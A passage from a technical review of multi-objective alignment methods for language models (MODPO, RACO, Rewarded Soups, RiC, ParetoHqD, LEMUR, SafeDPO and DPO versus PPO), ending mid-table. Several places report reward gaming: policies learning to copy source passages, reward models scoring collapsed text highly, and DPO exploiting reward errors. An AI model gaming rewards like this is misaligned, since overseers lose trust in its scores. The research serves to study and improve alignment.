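MOC's twofold lead over MORLHF on humour probably overstates its advantage. A policy trained for one weighting can in principle do anything that a conditioned policy does at that weighting, so the gap should be smaller. MORLHF used five weightings instead of eleven, which may explain some of the difference, but it was probably also less well trained. Another of He and colleagues' comparisons gives MODPO a hypervolume of only 3.75 on harmlessness and helpfulness, but that figure comes from a single policy at equal weights, which can cover only one rectangle.

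### Does the model obey weights it was not trained on?

Hypervolume doesn't measure whether users get the balance they asked for. A model that swapped its responses to weights of 0.2 and 0.8 would have the same hypervolume. He et al. therefore also use Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings. It is 1 if the policies' reward balances fall in the same order as the requested weights, and −1 if the order is reversed.

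At the weightings used in training, MOC and MORLHF each scored 1.00 in both settings, although MORLHF had only five policies. Rewarded Soups scored 1.00 and 0.96, and RiC scored 0.78 and 0.91.

To test new weights, He and colleagues drew four random groups of preference vectors. MOC had a tau of 1.00 on every group in both settings, while RiC's ranged from 0.6 to 1.00. MOC also had the higher hypervolume each time. These results are encouraging, but the test was fairly easy because training had covered every weight from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, so a new weight such as 0.37 lay between two that had been used in training. The scores are also consistent with groups of about five vectors, in which a single swapped pair lowers tau to 0.8.

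Control seems to get harder as objectives are added. With three objectives, MOC's average tau was 0.66 and RiC's was 0.33. Helpfulness followed its weight least closely, at 0.51. Some test vectors had the same weight for an objective, so even a model that followed the weights perfectly would have scored slightly below 1, but these ties explain only a small part of the drop.

MO-ODPO's tests are weaker evidence about new weights, because training could draw all eleven of the test weightings. Rewarded Soups trained only at the extremes, so every balance between its specialists is new. On summaries, it nearly matched separate policies, which is some of the better evidence that a model can handle untrained weights.

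Kendall's tau measures only order, so a model whose helpfulness barely rises between weights of 0.1 and 0.8 and then jumps would still score 1. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that weights in the prompt guide the outcome but don't guarantee it, so a high harmlessness weight can't replace a safety limit.

### When nobody can state the weights

Most users couldn't say whether they want a helpfulness weight of 0.6 or 0.7, but they can choose between two responses. If reward models already exist, these choices narrow down the weights. In the running example, if w is the weight on helpfulness, the full answer scores 4w − 2, the safe partial answer scores 1 and the refusal scores 2 − 3w. A user who prefers the partial answer to the full one must have w below 0.75, and one who also prefers it to the refusal must have w above 0.33. Real choices are noisy, so a developer would fit w with the Bradley-Terry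 formula, much as Williams fitted weights to a whole dataset.

*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tackles a harder case, in which the rewards are also unknown. Several teachers each compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, and LEMUR trains a separate reward model for each teacher. It then trains a set of policies, each with different weights on the teachers, and adjusts those weights during training to spread the policies along the front. As new comparisons arrive, it updates the reward models and rescores the agent's past experience. LEMUR leaves the final weighting of the teachers to the people involved, who look at the finished policies and choose one.

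The main version of LEMUR still needs some weights, because each teacher judges clips under a stated trade-off between basic qualities such as speed and energy use, and the algorithm takes that trade-off as input. Adikari and colleagues also tried ordinary reward models that don't need this information, and report that LEMUR still found good compromises.

LEMUR was tested on simulated control tasks, including a running robot and a robot arm closing a drawer, not on language models. The teachers were programs with conflicting goals. Training one reward model on all their comparisons led to almost no progress, while LEMUR came closest to an agent trained on the true rewards. But the evaluation matched each teacher with the policy in the set that suited it best. Two policies that each served one teacher would therefore do well even if no policy offered a good compromise, and a method that trains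 only one policy is at a disadvantage. Compared with PbMORL, which also trains six policies, LEMUR had a clearly higher hypervolume on one of the four tasks and a similar one on the rest.

In a small test, two of the paper's authors acted as teachers and made 200 comparisons each, in under half an hour. One wanted fast running and the other calm movement, and LEMUR produced a policy between the two. This shows that LEMUR can learn from human judgements, but these teachers knew how it worked.

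Drago and colleagues ask how much a developer can learn from one expert who never names the objectives and can answer "incomparable". Their model gives each of the four possible answers a score and turns the scores into probabilities. For two objectives, let δ₁ and δ₂ be the first option's lead on each. The scores are

first is better: (δ₁ + δ₂) / 2
second is better: −(δ₁ + δ₂) / 2
equal: α
incomparable: γ |δ₁ − δ₂| / √2 + β

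The probability of each of the expert's four possible judgments is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of all four exponentials. With α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 1, the expert calls the full answer and the refusal incomparable 97% of the time, because each is far ahead on one objective. If one response leads by 2 on both objectives, the expert prefers it 73% of the time and calls the pair incomparable 10% of the time.

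With unlimited answers of this kind, a developer can learn the sum of the objectives, and so can always find the best policy for equal weights. With two objectives, however, the answers still don't show which learned reward corresponds to which objective, or how large the conflict between the objectives is. If the learned conflict is half its true size, a weight of 0.8 on the first learned reward corresponds to a true weight of 0.65, or 0.35 if the labels are swapped. The resulting policies are still on the true front, but they may cover only its middle.

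With three objectives, infinitely many sets of rewards fit the same answers, and policies far from equal weights are only approximately optimal. With more than three, the guarantees become vacuous. So for a language model with a dozen objectives, asking about each quality separately looks far more practical. Drago and colleagues illustrate their theory on a small grid world and have not tested it on a language model.

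## How do offline methods train for several objectives without reinforcement learning?

Offline methods learn from stored responses instead of rollouts, and they build the desired trade-off between objectives into either the loss or the data. MODPO and several related methods change the DPO loss. Rewards-in-Context and ParetoHqD keep the standard supervised fine-tuning loss and change the prompts or which responses the model is trained on.

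### From DPO to MODPO

DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the earlier formula for the best policy under a reward and a KL penalty, rearranged to give the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

where π_r is the best policy for the reward r. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so the β log Z(x) term, which nobody can compute, cancels:

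P(A preferred to B) = σ( β log( π_r(A|x) / π_ref(A|x) ) − β log( π_r(B|x) / π_ref(B|x) ) )

DPO replaces π_r with the policy being trained and maximizes the probability of the choices people made. This turns fitting a reward model and finding its best policy into one classification problem.

The same rearrangement works for a weighted sum of rewards, with w·r on the left and its best policy π_w on the right. The difficulty is that annotators compare responses on helpfulness or on harmlessness, not on a weighted sum of the two, so there are no labels to fit. Zhou and colleagues get around this by taking the comparisons for one objective, k, and solving for that objective's reward:

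r_k(x, y) = (1/w_k) [ β log( π_w(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x) − Σ_{i≠k} w_i r_i(x, y) ]

Z(x) again cancels when two responses to one prompt are subtracted. If y⁺ is the response that annotators preferred on objective k and y⁻ is the other one, the MODPO loss is

−log σ( (β/w_k) [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ) ] − (1/w_k) Σ_{i≠k} w_i [ r_i(x, y⁺) − r_i(x, y⁻) ] )

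The last part is called the margin. Information about objective k comes from the stored comparison, and information about the other objectives comes from reward models through the margin. When w_k = 1, the margin disappears and the loss is ordinary DPO. MODPO adds two lines of code to DPO.

### A check on two responses

In the earlier example, the full answer, A, leads the safe partial answer, B, by 1 on helpfulness and trails it by 3 on harmlessness. Let β = 1, give both objectives a weight of 0.5, and take the comparisons from the helpfulness data. Write Δ for the change in the log-probability of A relative to B:

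Δ = log( π(A|x) / π_ref(A|x) ) − log( π(B|x) / π_ref(B|x) )

The harmlessness margin is −3, so the logit (the number inside σ) is 2Δ + 3. Annotators judging helpfulness choose A with probability σ(1), or 73%. The loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches that rate, so 2Δ + 3 = 1 and Δ = −1. The weighted sums of the rewards are 0 for A and 1 for B, so the best policy for the weighted sum also has Δ = −1. With weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, the logit is 1.25Δ + 0.75 and the loss is lowest at Δ = 0.2, which again matches the best policy for the weighted sum.

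With equal weights, then, training makes A less likely relative to B by a factor of 2.7, although most annotators found A more helpful. This happens because the margin raises the predicted probability that annotators choose A. Before training, Δ is 0 and the logit is 3, which gives a predicted probability of 95%. Only 73% of annotators choose A, so training lowers Δ until the prediction matches. The decrease comes from the minority of comparisons that B wins, each of which, at this starting point, lowers Δ about twenty times as much as each comparison that A wins raises it.

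### When the equivalence holds

Zhou and colleagues write that, in theory, MODPO has the same optimal policies as MORLHF. They prove that any reward can be written in the form the loss uses, up to a constant for each prompt. The loss can therefore express the correct solution, but finding it requires further conditions.

The rewards in the margin have to be exact. If the harmlessness model scores A only 1 point below B instead of 3, the logit becomes 2Δ + 1 and the solution is Δ = 0. Training then leaves the dangerous answer, A, as likely relative to B as it was originally.

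The data also have to cover the responses that matter, because comparisons between A and B determine only the ratio of their probabilities. A policy that gives A, B and the refusal probabilities of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20 has the same loss on those comparisons as one that gives them 0.003, 0.005 and 0.992. Only comparisons that include the refusal can rule out the second policy. The data must also show that annotators prefer A 73% of the time, but many datasets record only one judgement for each pair. If that judgement favours A, the loss for the pair keeps falling as A becomes more likely relative to B, so the policy has to learn the 73% rate from similar pairs.

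Finally, the policy must be flexible enough to fit the right ratios on every prompt at once. These methods are also limited to a weighted sum of the objectives. Zhou and colleagues list as a limitation their assumption that human preferences combine linearly.

MODPO can also work without human comparisons. If a coin toss labels each pair, the best prediction is 50%, so the logit must be zero and Δ must equal the weighted difference in rewards divided by β. For A and B, that again gives −1. Zhou and colleagues used this method to train on relevance, factuality and completeness together, since they had reward models for all three.

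### How well MODPO works

The safety test started from a reproduction of Alpaca-7B and used 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, a dataset of risky prompts with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. In one version, the same public reward and cost models relabelled the data and scored the trained policies. MODPO's front was at least as good as MORLHF's at both KL strengths tested, 0.1 and 0.5. MODPO generally did better on helpfulness, while MORLHF did slightly better on harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues suggest that harmlessness is easy to learn through reinforcement learning because a policy can achieve it by refusing.

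They also measured how far each policy had moved from the reference model, because a small gain in reward may not justify a large drift. At β = 0.1, MODPO achieved its lead without extra drift. At β = 0.5, its lead was larger, but it drifted slightly further.

With the original human labels, the two methods again produced similar fronts, though MODPO's looked better. GPT-4 judged harmlessness here, but GPT-3.5 judged helpfulness because rating the helpfulness of answers to such prompts violated GPT-4's content policy.

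On QA-Feedback, the question-answering data that Wu and colleagues collected for fine-grained RLHF, MODPO beat MORLHF more clearly. Zhou and colleagues paired overall preference with each of relevance, factuality and completeness. The gap was widest for relevance and factuality, whose reward models output only +1 or −1 for each segment. Zhou and colleagues think the jumps between these values made MORLHF's updates noisier. MODPO also won by a large margin with three objectives. But the evaluation used the same reward models as training, and some policies with a high weight on factuality or completeness had learned to copy the source passages.

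No human judged any of these policies, which Zhou and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The results support the claim that MODPO can match MORLHF on single-turn prompts with 7-billion-parameter models. They provide little evidence about conversations or reasoning, which Zhou and colleagues did not test.

### Weighting the losses instead of the rewards

MODPO still needs a reward model for every objective but one. A developer with comparisons for each objective could avoid reward models by computing a separate DPO loss for each and adding the losses with weights, but this leads to a different policy than a weighted sum of rewards. In the example, annotators choose A 73% of the time on helpfulness and 5% of the time on harmlessness. Equal loss weights make the policy fit the average of the two rates, 39%, which gives Δ = −0.45. Weighting the rewards equally instead averages how much A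 leads on each objective, which gives Δ = −1. In Zhou and colleagues' synthetic tests, MODPO consistently beat both loss weighting and averaging the parameters of two DPO specialists.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, object to loss weighting for another reason, which is that the gradients can conflict. Their method, RACO, keeps the separate DPO losses and adjusts each update:

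1. Average the objectives' gradients using the user's weights.
2. Find the mixture of gradients that would most help whichever objective gains least.
3. In that mixture, cut each objective's share down to the user's weight for it if the share is larger.
4. Add a correction in the direction of the mixture, with a length equal to a fraction c of the average gradient's length.

Without the third step, this is the existing method conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), with user weights in place of equal ones. In the earlier example, with gradients of (4, 0) for helpfulness and (−1, 1) for harmlessness, the equal-weight average raised helpfulness by 6 and lowered harmlessness by 1. With c = 0.5, the correction points entirely along the harmlessness gradient, and the update becomes (0.94, 1.06), which raises helpfulness by 3.8 and harmlessness by 0.1.

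The third step, clipping, guards against corrections that favour an objective the user cares little about. Suppose the user's weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the mixture's shares are 0.4 and 0.6. Clipping reduces the 0.6 to 0.2, so the less important objective falls from three fifths of the mixture to a third. Clipping has no effect when the mixture contains only one objective, as in the gradient example, because the fourth step restores the correction to its full length.

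Chen and colleagues prove that training with RACO approaches stationary points of the weighted loss. These points are also Pareto stationary, because Pareto stationarity only requires some weighted average of the gradients to be zero. Plain loss weighting has the same possible end points as RACO. For A and B, both methods would settle at Δ = −0.45. Any advantage of RACO must come from the path it takes during training, either because it reaches a better stationary point in a large network or because it has made more balanced progress when training stops.

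### Results for RACO

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B to summarise Reddit posts, with human judgements of quality as one objective and brevity as the other. The shorter summary in each pair always won on brevity, but annotators had judged it worse in 60% of about 93,000 pairs. For each objective, the researchers measured how strongly each policy favoured the winning summary in 2,000 held-out pairs. When the objectives had unequal weights, loss weighting and AMoPO, a 2025 method that adapts the weights during training, generally improved the favoured objective and harmed the other. RACO improved both objectives and had the best Pareto front for both models.

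On this measure, a pair with opposite winners cannot contribute to a joint gain, because whatever the policy gains on quality it loses on brevity. RACO must therefore have improved on the pairs where quality and brevity agreed, which is useful but does not resolve the conflict. The measure also uses stored summaries, not ones the policy writes. To test new summaries, Chen and colleagues had judge models score summaries of 2,000 posts for quality and faithfulness, and RACO again had the better front.

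The safety results are more mixed. Chen and colleagues trained base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, and had GPT-5.1 compare RACO's responses with those of loss weighting and AMoPO. GPT-5.1 judged both helpfulness and harmlessness, with instructions to put harmlessness first. With a helpfulness weight of 0.8, RACO won all eight comparisons, with win rates from 53% to 77%. With equal weights, its win rates ranged from 47% to 71%, and three of the eight were below 50%. With a helpfulness weight of 0.2, one rate was as low as 43%. The percentages are consistent with 166 judgements per comparison, so rates within about 8 points of 50% could easily be due to chance. Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker results to RACO giving up a little harmlessness for much more helpfulness, which a judge that puts harmlessness first would not reward.

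Chen and colleagues did not compare RACO with MODPO. The user's weights appear in MODPO's loss, and Zhou and colleagues trained each margin model once for all weightings, although Chen and colleagues write that MODPO needs different reward models for different weightings and does not accept the user's weights as input. RACO also adds a setting to tune, c, which Chen and colleagues set to 0.4 for some models and 0.7 or 0.8 for others. The clearest support for clipping, their own addition, is a test in which RACO without it did worse at weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and about the same near equal weights.

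Developers can also remove conflicts from the data before training. Xu, Tong and colleagues, in *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency*, use reward models to identify examples that improve every objective at once, and prove that only such examples reduce the conflict. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, also select data to handle preferences that conflict across aspects. But if a developer kept only pairs with the same winner on both objectives, the summary dataset would lose 60% of its pairs. It would also lose the comparison between A and B, even though the policy has to learn a trade-off in cases like this.

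### Asking for high scores in the prompt

Rewards-in-Context (RiC), by Yang and colleagues, fine-tunes a model on individually scored responses, so it needs no comparisons. Reward models score every response in an existing dataset, and RiC rescales each reward model's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then adds the scores to the prompt, rounded to one decimal place, and fine-tunes the model to reproduce the response. In the running example, the model would learn to write the full answer when the prompt ends with scores of 2 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, and to refuse when those scores are −1 and 2. Bad responses stay in the training data because they teach the model what low scores mean. After training, a user who wants a helpful and harmless answer puts high scores for both in the prompt.

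Most users have weights in mind rather than scores, so RiC converts the weights into scores to request. With two objectives, it requests the maximum score for any objective with a weight of at least 0.5. For an objective with a lower weight, it doubles the weight and requests the score at that fraction of the range. If helpfulness has a weight of 0.8 and harmlessness 0.2, RiC requests the highest helpfulness in the data and a harmlessness score 40% of the way up the range. A simpler rule would use each weight directly as the fraction, but equal weights would then request middling scores on both objectives, although better responses may exist. Yang and colleagues found that RiC's rule gave better fronts than the simpler one, and that a smoother alternative did about as well as RiC's rule.

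With equal weights, RiC now requests the maximum on both objectives, a combination that may not exist in the data. None of the three responses in the running example has it. Unlike MODPO, RiC has no formula linking its result to the best policy for a weighted sum. It relies on the model to extrapolate sensibly from the combinations it has seen.

A short online stage is meant to help with this. The model generates new responses with one target score chosen at random and the rest set to their maximum. RiC discards responses that score in the lowest 70% on every objective and applies the same filter to the original examples it reuses. Offline training alone gave a good Pareto front, and each of two online rounds improved it.

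Yang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on Anthropic's assistant data and on Reddit summaries. RiC achieved a better front than MORLHF and Rewarded Soups on both tasks. Much of its lead on summaries may come from the model it started with. The original Llama model scored well on faithfulness, but supervised fine-tuning on the dataset's preferred summaries lowered that score. RiC started from the original model, while MORLHF and Rewarded Soups started from the fine-tuned one and did not regain the lost faithfulness. All the scores came from the reward models that had labelled the training data.

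Letting users set the scores also creates a safety problem, because a malicious user can request low harmlessness and RiC has trained the model to comply. Yang and colleagues note that all methods of this type share this problem, and they recommend more checks and filters.

UC-MOA's prompts name a utility function instead of target scores because language models can be unreliable with numbers, sometimes failing to tell which of 9.11 and 9.8 is larger. Each function is non-linear and combines a response's scores into one number, which rises whenever any score rises. The functions differ in how much weight they give each objective. Each training response is labelled with a symbol for the function that gives it the highest value, and at inference the user's preference determines which symbol goes in the prompt. Cheng and colleagues report better Pareto fronts than RiC's. However, a model trained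 with ten functions offers only ten balances between the objectives, whereas RiC accepts any combination of target scores.

### Copying a hundred good responses

*ParetoHqD* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) criticises RiC's translation rule and its use of the whole dataset. The first criticism is that every helpfulness weight above 0.5 requests the same helpfulness, but this is weaker than it sounds because the requested harmlessness still changes with every weight. The objection to the data is stronger because most responses in Anthropic's dataset have middling scores on both objectives, so training on all of them gives the model few examples of the high scores that users will request.

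ParetoHqD trains on a very small set of responses for each preference vector. It first collects the responses that no other response in the dataset beats on every objective, then removes them and collects the next such layer, until it has enough. To choose among these, it represents the preference as a line through the space of scores. The line starts at the ideal point, where every reward has its maximum, and passes through

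W = r_min + w (r_max − r_min)

with the calculation done separately for each objective. If both rewards run from −3 to 3 and the weights are 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, W is (1.8, −1.8). Moving from the ideal point to W gives up 1.2 points of helpfulness and 4.8 of harmlessness, so responses along the line sacrifice four times as much of the less important quality. ParetoHqD fine-tunes on the 100 responses closest to the line.

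Training on such a small set risks overfitting, so ParetoHqD adds a second stage. It generates responses to 10,000 further prompts using the three first-stage models with weights nearest to all helpfulness, all harmlessness and an equal split. It then applies the same selection to these responses and trains each policy on another 50. The method is therefore not purely offline. It also produces a separate policy for every preference vector.

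Gu and colleagues tested it with Llama-2-7B on Anthropic's data. One of the baselines, MOD, combines the next-token predictions of several specialist models during generation. The table shows the hypervolume of each front and the share of collapsed responses, which Gu and colleagues defined as those with fewer than five words or with a short phrase repeated more than three times.

| Method | Weightings | Hypervolume | Collapsed responses |
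|---|---|---|---|
| MORLHF | 5 | 0.378 | 35.4% |
| Rewarded Soups | 11 | 0.361 | 31.3% |
| MOD | 11 | 0.355 | 49.7% |
| MODPO | 5 | 0.507 | 14.0% |
| RiC | 11 | 0.633 | 41.9% |
| ParetoHqD | 11 | 0.753 | 7.0% |

ParetoHqD had the best front and used less than half of RiC's GPU-hours. The table also provides some outside evidence on MODPO, which clearly beat MORLHF with the same number of weightings. But the MORLHF baseline was probably not well trained, since a third of its responses collapsed, compared with only 18.6% for the untrained Llama model. RiC had a high hypervolume even though 42% of its responses collapsed, so the reward models evidently gave good scores to a lot of broken text.

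Gu and colleagues attribute the collapse to weighted sums, but their ablation suggests that nearly all of the improvement comes from using a few good examples, however a developer picks them. They argue that a weighted sum can give very different responses the same score. With equal weights, for instance, a dangerous but helpful answer can tie with a bland one, and a model that learns from both receives mixed signals. But when they kept the first stage and picked the 100 responses by weighted sum instead of by distance from the line, collapse rose only from 6.1% to 6.7%, compared with 35.7% for supervised fine-tuning on the full dataset.

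Selecting responses by the line instead of by weighted sum matters more for variety. The earlier argument that weighted sums miss nothing assumes policies that mix responses, so it does not apply when a developer picks individual responses to copy. If the best responses in a dataset form a front with a dent, the responses with the highest weighted sums always lie outside the dent. Gu and colleagues confirmed this on a subset of the data they built to have a dent. Selection by weighted sum took no examples from the dent, and the resulting policies left a gap there. The front in the full dataset had no dent, but the line still produced a wider range of policies because the responses it selected for different weights overlapped less.

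Another weakness is that the selection compares responses to different prompts, even though ordinary reward models may not score them on the same scale. A polite answer may reach the front because its question was easy, while the best possible answer to a risky question is left out. RiC has the same weakness because it rescales scores over the whole dataset. Gu and colleagues also expect their method to need considerably more computation as the number of objectives grows.

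### Adding a safety limit without PPO

For any fixed λ, Safe RLHF's combined score R − λC is a weighted sum, so a form of DPO can replace PPO. The remaining problem is to find the λ that meets the safety limit.

Constrained DPO (C-DPO), which Liu, Sun and Zheng proposed in 2024, does this by running DPO in repeated rounds. A reward model and a cost model score stored pairs of responses, and the response with the higher R − λC is labeled as preferred. After each round, the developer estimates the average cost of the new policy's responses, raises λ if that cost is above the limit or lowers λ if it is below, and labels the pairs again. In the running example, A has a reward of 2 and a cost of 2, while B has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1, so A is preferred when λ is below 1/3 and B when λ is above it. C-DPO avoids PPO and its critics, but it still needs both scoring models and has to sample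 some responses to measure the cost.

*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO* (2025) removes the separate scoring models. It first trains one policy, π_R, on the helpfulness comparisons with ordinary DPO. By the DPO formula, β log(π_R/π_ref) then serves as the helpfulness reward. A second policy trains on the harmfulness comparisons. If y_h is the more harmful response and y_l the less harmful one, its loss is

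−log σ( (1/λ) [ β log( π_R(y_h|x) / π_R(y_l|x) ) − β log( π(y_h|x) / π(y_l|x) ) ] )

The reference model's probabilities cancel. This is the MODPO loss in different notation. The comparisons are the harmfulness data, the margin comes from the first policy, and λ is the ratio of the two weights. For A and B with β = λ = 1, the solution is Δ = −2, which matches the difference in R − λC.

Comparisons rank responses but don't fix a zero point for the scores, so to adjust λ a developer also needs judgements of whether the current policy's responses are safe. The paper proves bounds on how far the final policy can exceed the limit and on how much helpfulness it can lose relative to the best policy that meets the limit.

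SafeDPO (Kim et al., 2025) needs neither scoring models nor a multiplier. It aims for the stricter rule that the policy should never give an unsafe response. The dataset needs only helpfulness comparisons and a safe or unsafe label for each response. If annotators preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, SafeDPO swaps the two so that the safe response becomes the preferred one. It then applies the DPO loss, with an optional offset that requires a wider gap when only one response is safe.

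In the running example, SafeDPO would reverse the comparison between A and B because A is unsafe. It would not change the comparison between the safe partial answer and the refusal, so the policy would still learn to prefer partial help. RePO produces the same ordering by ignoring costs below zero. MODPO with equal weights would have a 30% chance of giving the dangerous answer, whereas SafeDPO's ideal policy never gives it.

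In practice, SafeDPO can only lower the probability of the unsafe responses in its data and others like them. It also treats every unsafe label as decisive, so a mistaken label reverses a correct preference. Safety labels also don't indicate which of two unsafe responses is worse, which matters for data like Safe RLHF's first round, where such pairs were common.

The methods differ a good deal in what they still need:

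| Method | Scoring models for training | New responses sampled | Policies trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted DPO losses, RACO | None | No | One per weighting |
| MODPO | One for every objective except one | No | One per weighting |
| RiC | One per objective | In the online stage | One |
| UC-MOA | One per objective, plus utility functions | In the online stage | One |
| ParetoHqD | One per objective | In the second stage | One per weighting |
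| C-DPO | Reward and cost models | To measure the cost | One per limit |
| Primal-dual DPO | A DPO-trained policy supplies the reward | To measure the cost | One per limit |
| SafeDPO | None | No | One |

Methods without reward models require more work from annotators. If a developer who already balances helpfulness and harmlessness wants to add factual accuracy, MODPO requires only a reward model for accuracy and retraining, because the existing comparisons stay valid. RACO also needs comparisons on accuracy, and checking facts takes annotators much longer than seeing which of two summaries is shorter.

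## When is offline training good enough, and when is online training worth its price?

Offline training is usually good enough when the stored responses resemble what the trained policy will write. Online training is worth the extra work when a program can check the answers, or when the policy has to find good responses that the dataset lacks. With the same labelled data, online training outperforms offline training in most controlled comparisons, but choosing a better dataset often makes a larger difference. Most of these comparisons used a single preference label, so they are weaker evidence about multi-objective training.

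### Why developers train offline

People usually choose offline training because it takes less compute and memory. Wang and colleagues call PPO-based RLHF resource-intensive because it keeps more models in memory than DPO and needs new rollouts. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments with several objectives, MODPO also took far less compute than MORLHF. The memory gap has since narrowed with GRPO, which removed the critic. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes GRPO as a turning point for training reasoning models, partly for this reason.

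Developers also expect offline training to be steadier. Gupta and colleagues call online reinforcement learning potentially unstable, and Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) give good evidence for this in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* They trained a 34-billion-parameter model to write programs. Before PPO, it solved 38.6% of a set of introductory problems within five attempts. PPO with small batches lowered this to 18.0%, but normalising the advantages, enlarging the batches and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4%.

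DPO can fail badly too. On harder programming problems, the same researchers' DPO model wrote meaningless code and solved none of them, while the model it was trained from solved 15.2%. Gupta and colleagues also warn that offline methods overfit quickly.

Simpler engineering is a third reason. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) attributes DPO's popularity among open-source developers to its ease of use, and lists Zephyr and Mixtral-Instruct among the models trained with it. But DPO may shift some of the work from the training software to the data. To get a safe model from DPO, Xu and colleagues had to fine-tune the starting model on safe responses and filter the comparisons.

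A developer can read a fixed dataset, remove bad examples and train on the same data again. This makes datasets easy to compare, and Ivison and colleagues tested 14 of them with DPO. Training on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers vote on anonymous models' answers, lowered a safety score from 91.8 to as low as 58.1. Online training can also reuse stored comparisons, because its reward model learns from them. Reuse is harder with several objectives. Gupta and colleagues note that comparisons for different objectives usually come in separate datasets, so a response with a helpfulness label may have no harmlessness label.

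### What a fixed dataset cannot correct

An offline loss measures the policy only on stored responses. As the MODPO example showed, comparisons determine only the relative probabilities of the responses they contain. If the data for the risky prompt compare only the full answer with the refusal, training on them does not teach the policy to give the safe partial answer, even though the best policy for equal weights gives that answer half the time.

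An online method can find the missing answer. The reference model produces it 30% of the time, so eight rollouts from the starting policy have a 94% chance of including it. Finding it only helps if the reward models score it sensibly, and they may not, because they may have been trained on the same incomplete comparisons.

Missing responses are a bigger problem with several objectives. If 20% of stored responses are good on each objective and the objectives are independent, only 4% are good on any two and 0.8% on any three. Conflict between objectives makes such responses even rarer. In most of Chen and colleagues' summary pairs, for example, neither summary was better on both quality and brevity.

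Online training starts with the same shortage. If 0.8% of the policy's responses are good on all three objectives, only 6% of groups of eight rollouts contain at least one. But unlike in a fixed dataset, the share of good responses grows during training, because each success makes similar responses more likely. Once the share reaches 10%, 57% of groups contain at least one.

Xu and colleagues prove that the policies PPO can reach by maximising a reward model fitted to the data are a proper subset of those that minimise the DPO loss. Leaving out the reward model therefore doesn't protect DPO from reward hacking. In a small simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one response from 0.11 to 0.23, even though that response was missing from the data. PPO's reward model made similar errors, but the KL penalty, measured on PPO's own rollouts, kept the policy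 from exploiting them.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, describe the difference in terms of coverage. They consider a dataset written by the reference model and look for a number C such that

π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ≤ C for every prompt x and response y

They prove that DPO is guaranteed to approach the best policy only if a reasonable C exists for every possible policy. Online RLHF needs this only for policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference model. If the reference model gives some response with a probability of one in a million, a policy that always gives that response requires a C of a million. A policy with a KL divergence of at most 0.1 on that prompt can give the response at most about 1.2% of the time, so C falls to about 12,000.

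The online condition is weaker, but 12,000 is still large. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a limited KL divergence doesn't guarantee good coverage by itself. Their result shows how DPO can fail where online training is protected, but not how often this happens with real datasets.

### Why a reward model can help at all

Online training sometimes outperforms offline training when both start from the same human judgements, even though sampling from the policy adds no new information about what people want and a reward model can only lose some of what the comparisons contained. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy et al., 2025) argues that the advantage comes from tasks where judging a response is easier than writing one. A reward model for such a task can be simple, so it needs fewer comparisons to learn. Reinforcement learning then searches only for policies that are best under a simple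 reward model, while offline training has to choose from a much larger set with the same data.

This suggests that online training should help most with objectives that are easy to check but hard to satisfy, such as writing a program that passes its tests. It should help less when judging a response takes as much skill as writing one. But *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) finds that when the reward model or the policy is too limited to represent the right answer, whether RLHF or DPO performs better depends on which model is limited and how.

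### DPO against PPO on safety data

Xu and colleagues ran the comparison closest to Safe RLHF. They used its dataset, which labels helpfulness and safety separately, but merged the two labels into a single preference for the more helpful response if both were safe, and for the safer one otherwise. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and scored the results with Safe RLHF's released evaluation models, which they had not used in training. The table gives helpfulness relative to the released Beaver model.

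| Training | Helpfulness | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on Alpaca data | −2.62 | 41.6% |
| DPO from that model | −4.19 | 55.4% |
| PPO from that model | 1.69 | 99.5% |
| DPO after further fine-tuning on safe responses | −1.62 | 71.8% |
| PPO after further fine-tuning on safe responses | 4.47 | 99.6% |
| As the second DPO run, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 2.46 | 80.8% |
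| As above, and without pairs of two safe responses | −2.86 | 95.8% |

The second DPO run did better than the first because its starting model had learned to write responses more like those in the comparisons. PPO did much better than DPO from either starting point.

The last two rows show how the choice of pairs can shift the balance between objectives. Removing pairs of two safe responses raised safety to 95.8% but lowered helpfulness by more than five points. Under the merging rule, helpfulness decided the preference only in those pairs, so without them every remaining comparison trained the model to prefer a safe response to an unsafe one. Separate losses or rewards for the two objectives might have avoided this, but Xu and colleagues did not test them.

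On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the gap was smaller. GPT-4 rated PPO's response better in 42% of comparisons and DPO's better in 30%. In programming, where tests supplied almost perfect rewards, PPO raised the share of hard problems solved from 15.2% to 22.4%. But a 7-billion-parameter model solved slightly fewer introductory problems after PPO than before, at 29.4% compared with 30.0%.

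### How much the dataset matters

Ivison and colleagues ran a broader comparison with Tülu 2, an open 13-billion-parameter model. They trained separate copies with DPO and PPO on each of five datasets, using the same labelled pairs for both methods, and tested the resulting models on 11 benchmarks. Before this training, the model averaged 56.8 overall and 91.8 on safety.

| Dataset | Average, DPO | Average, PPO | Safety, DPO | Safety, PPO |
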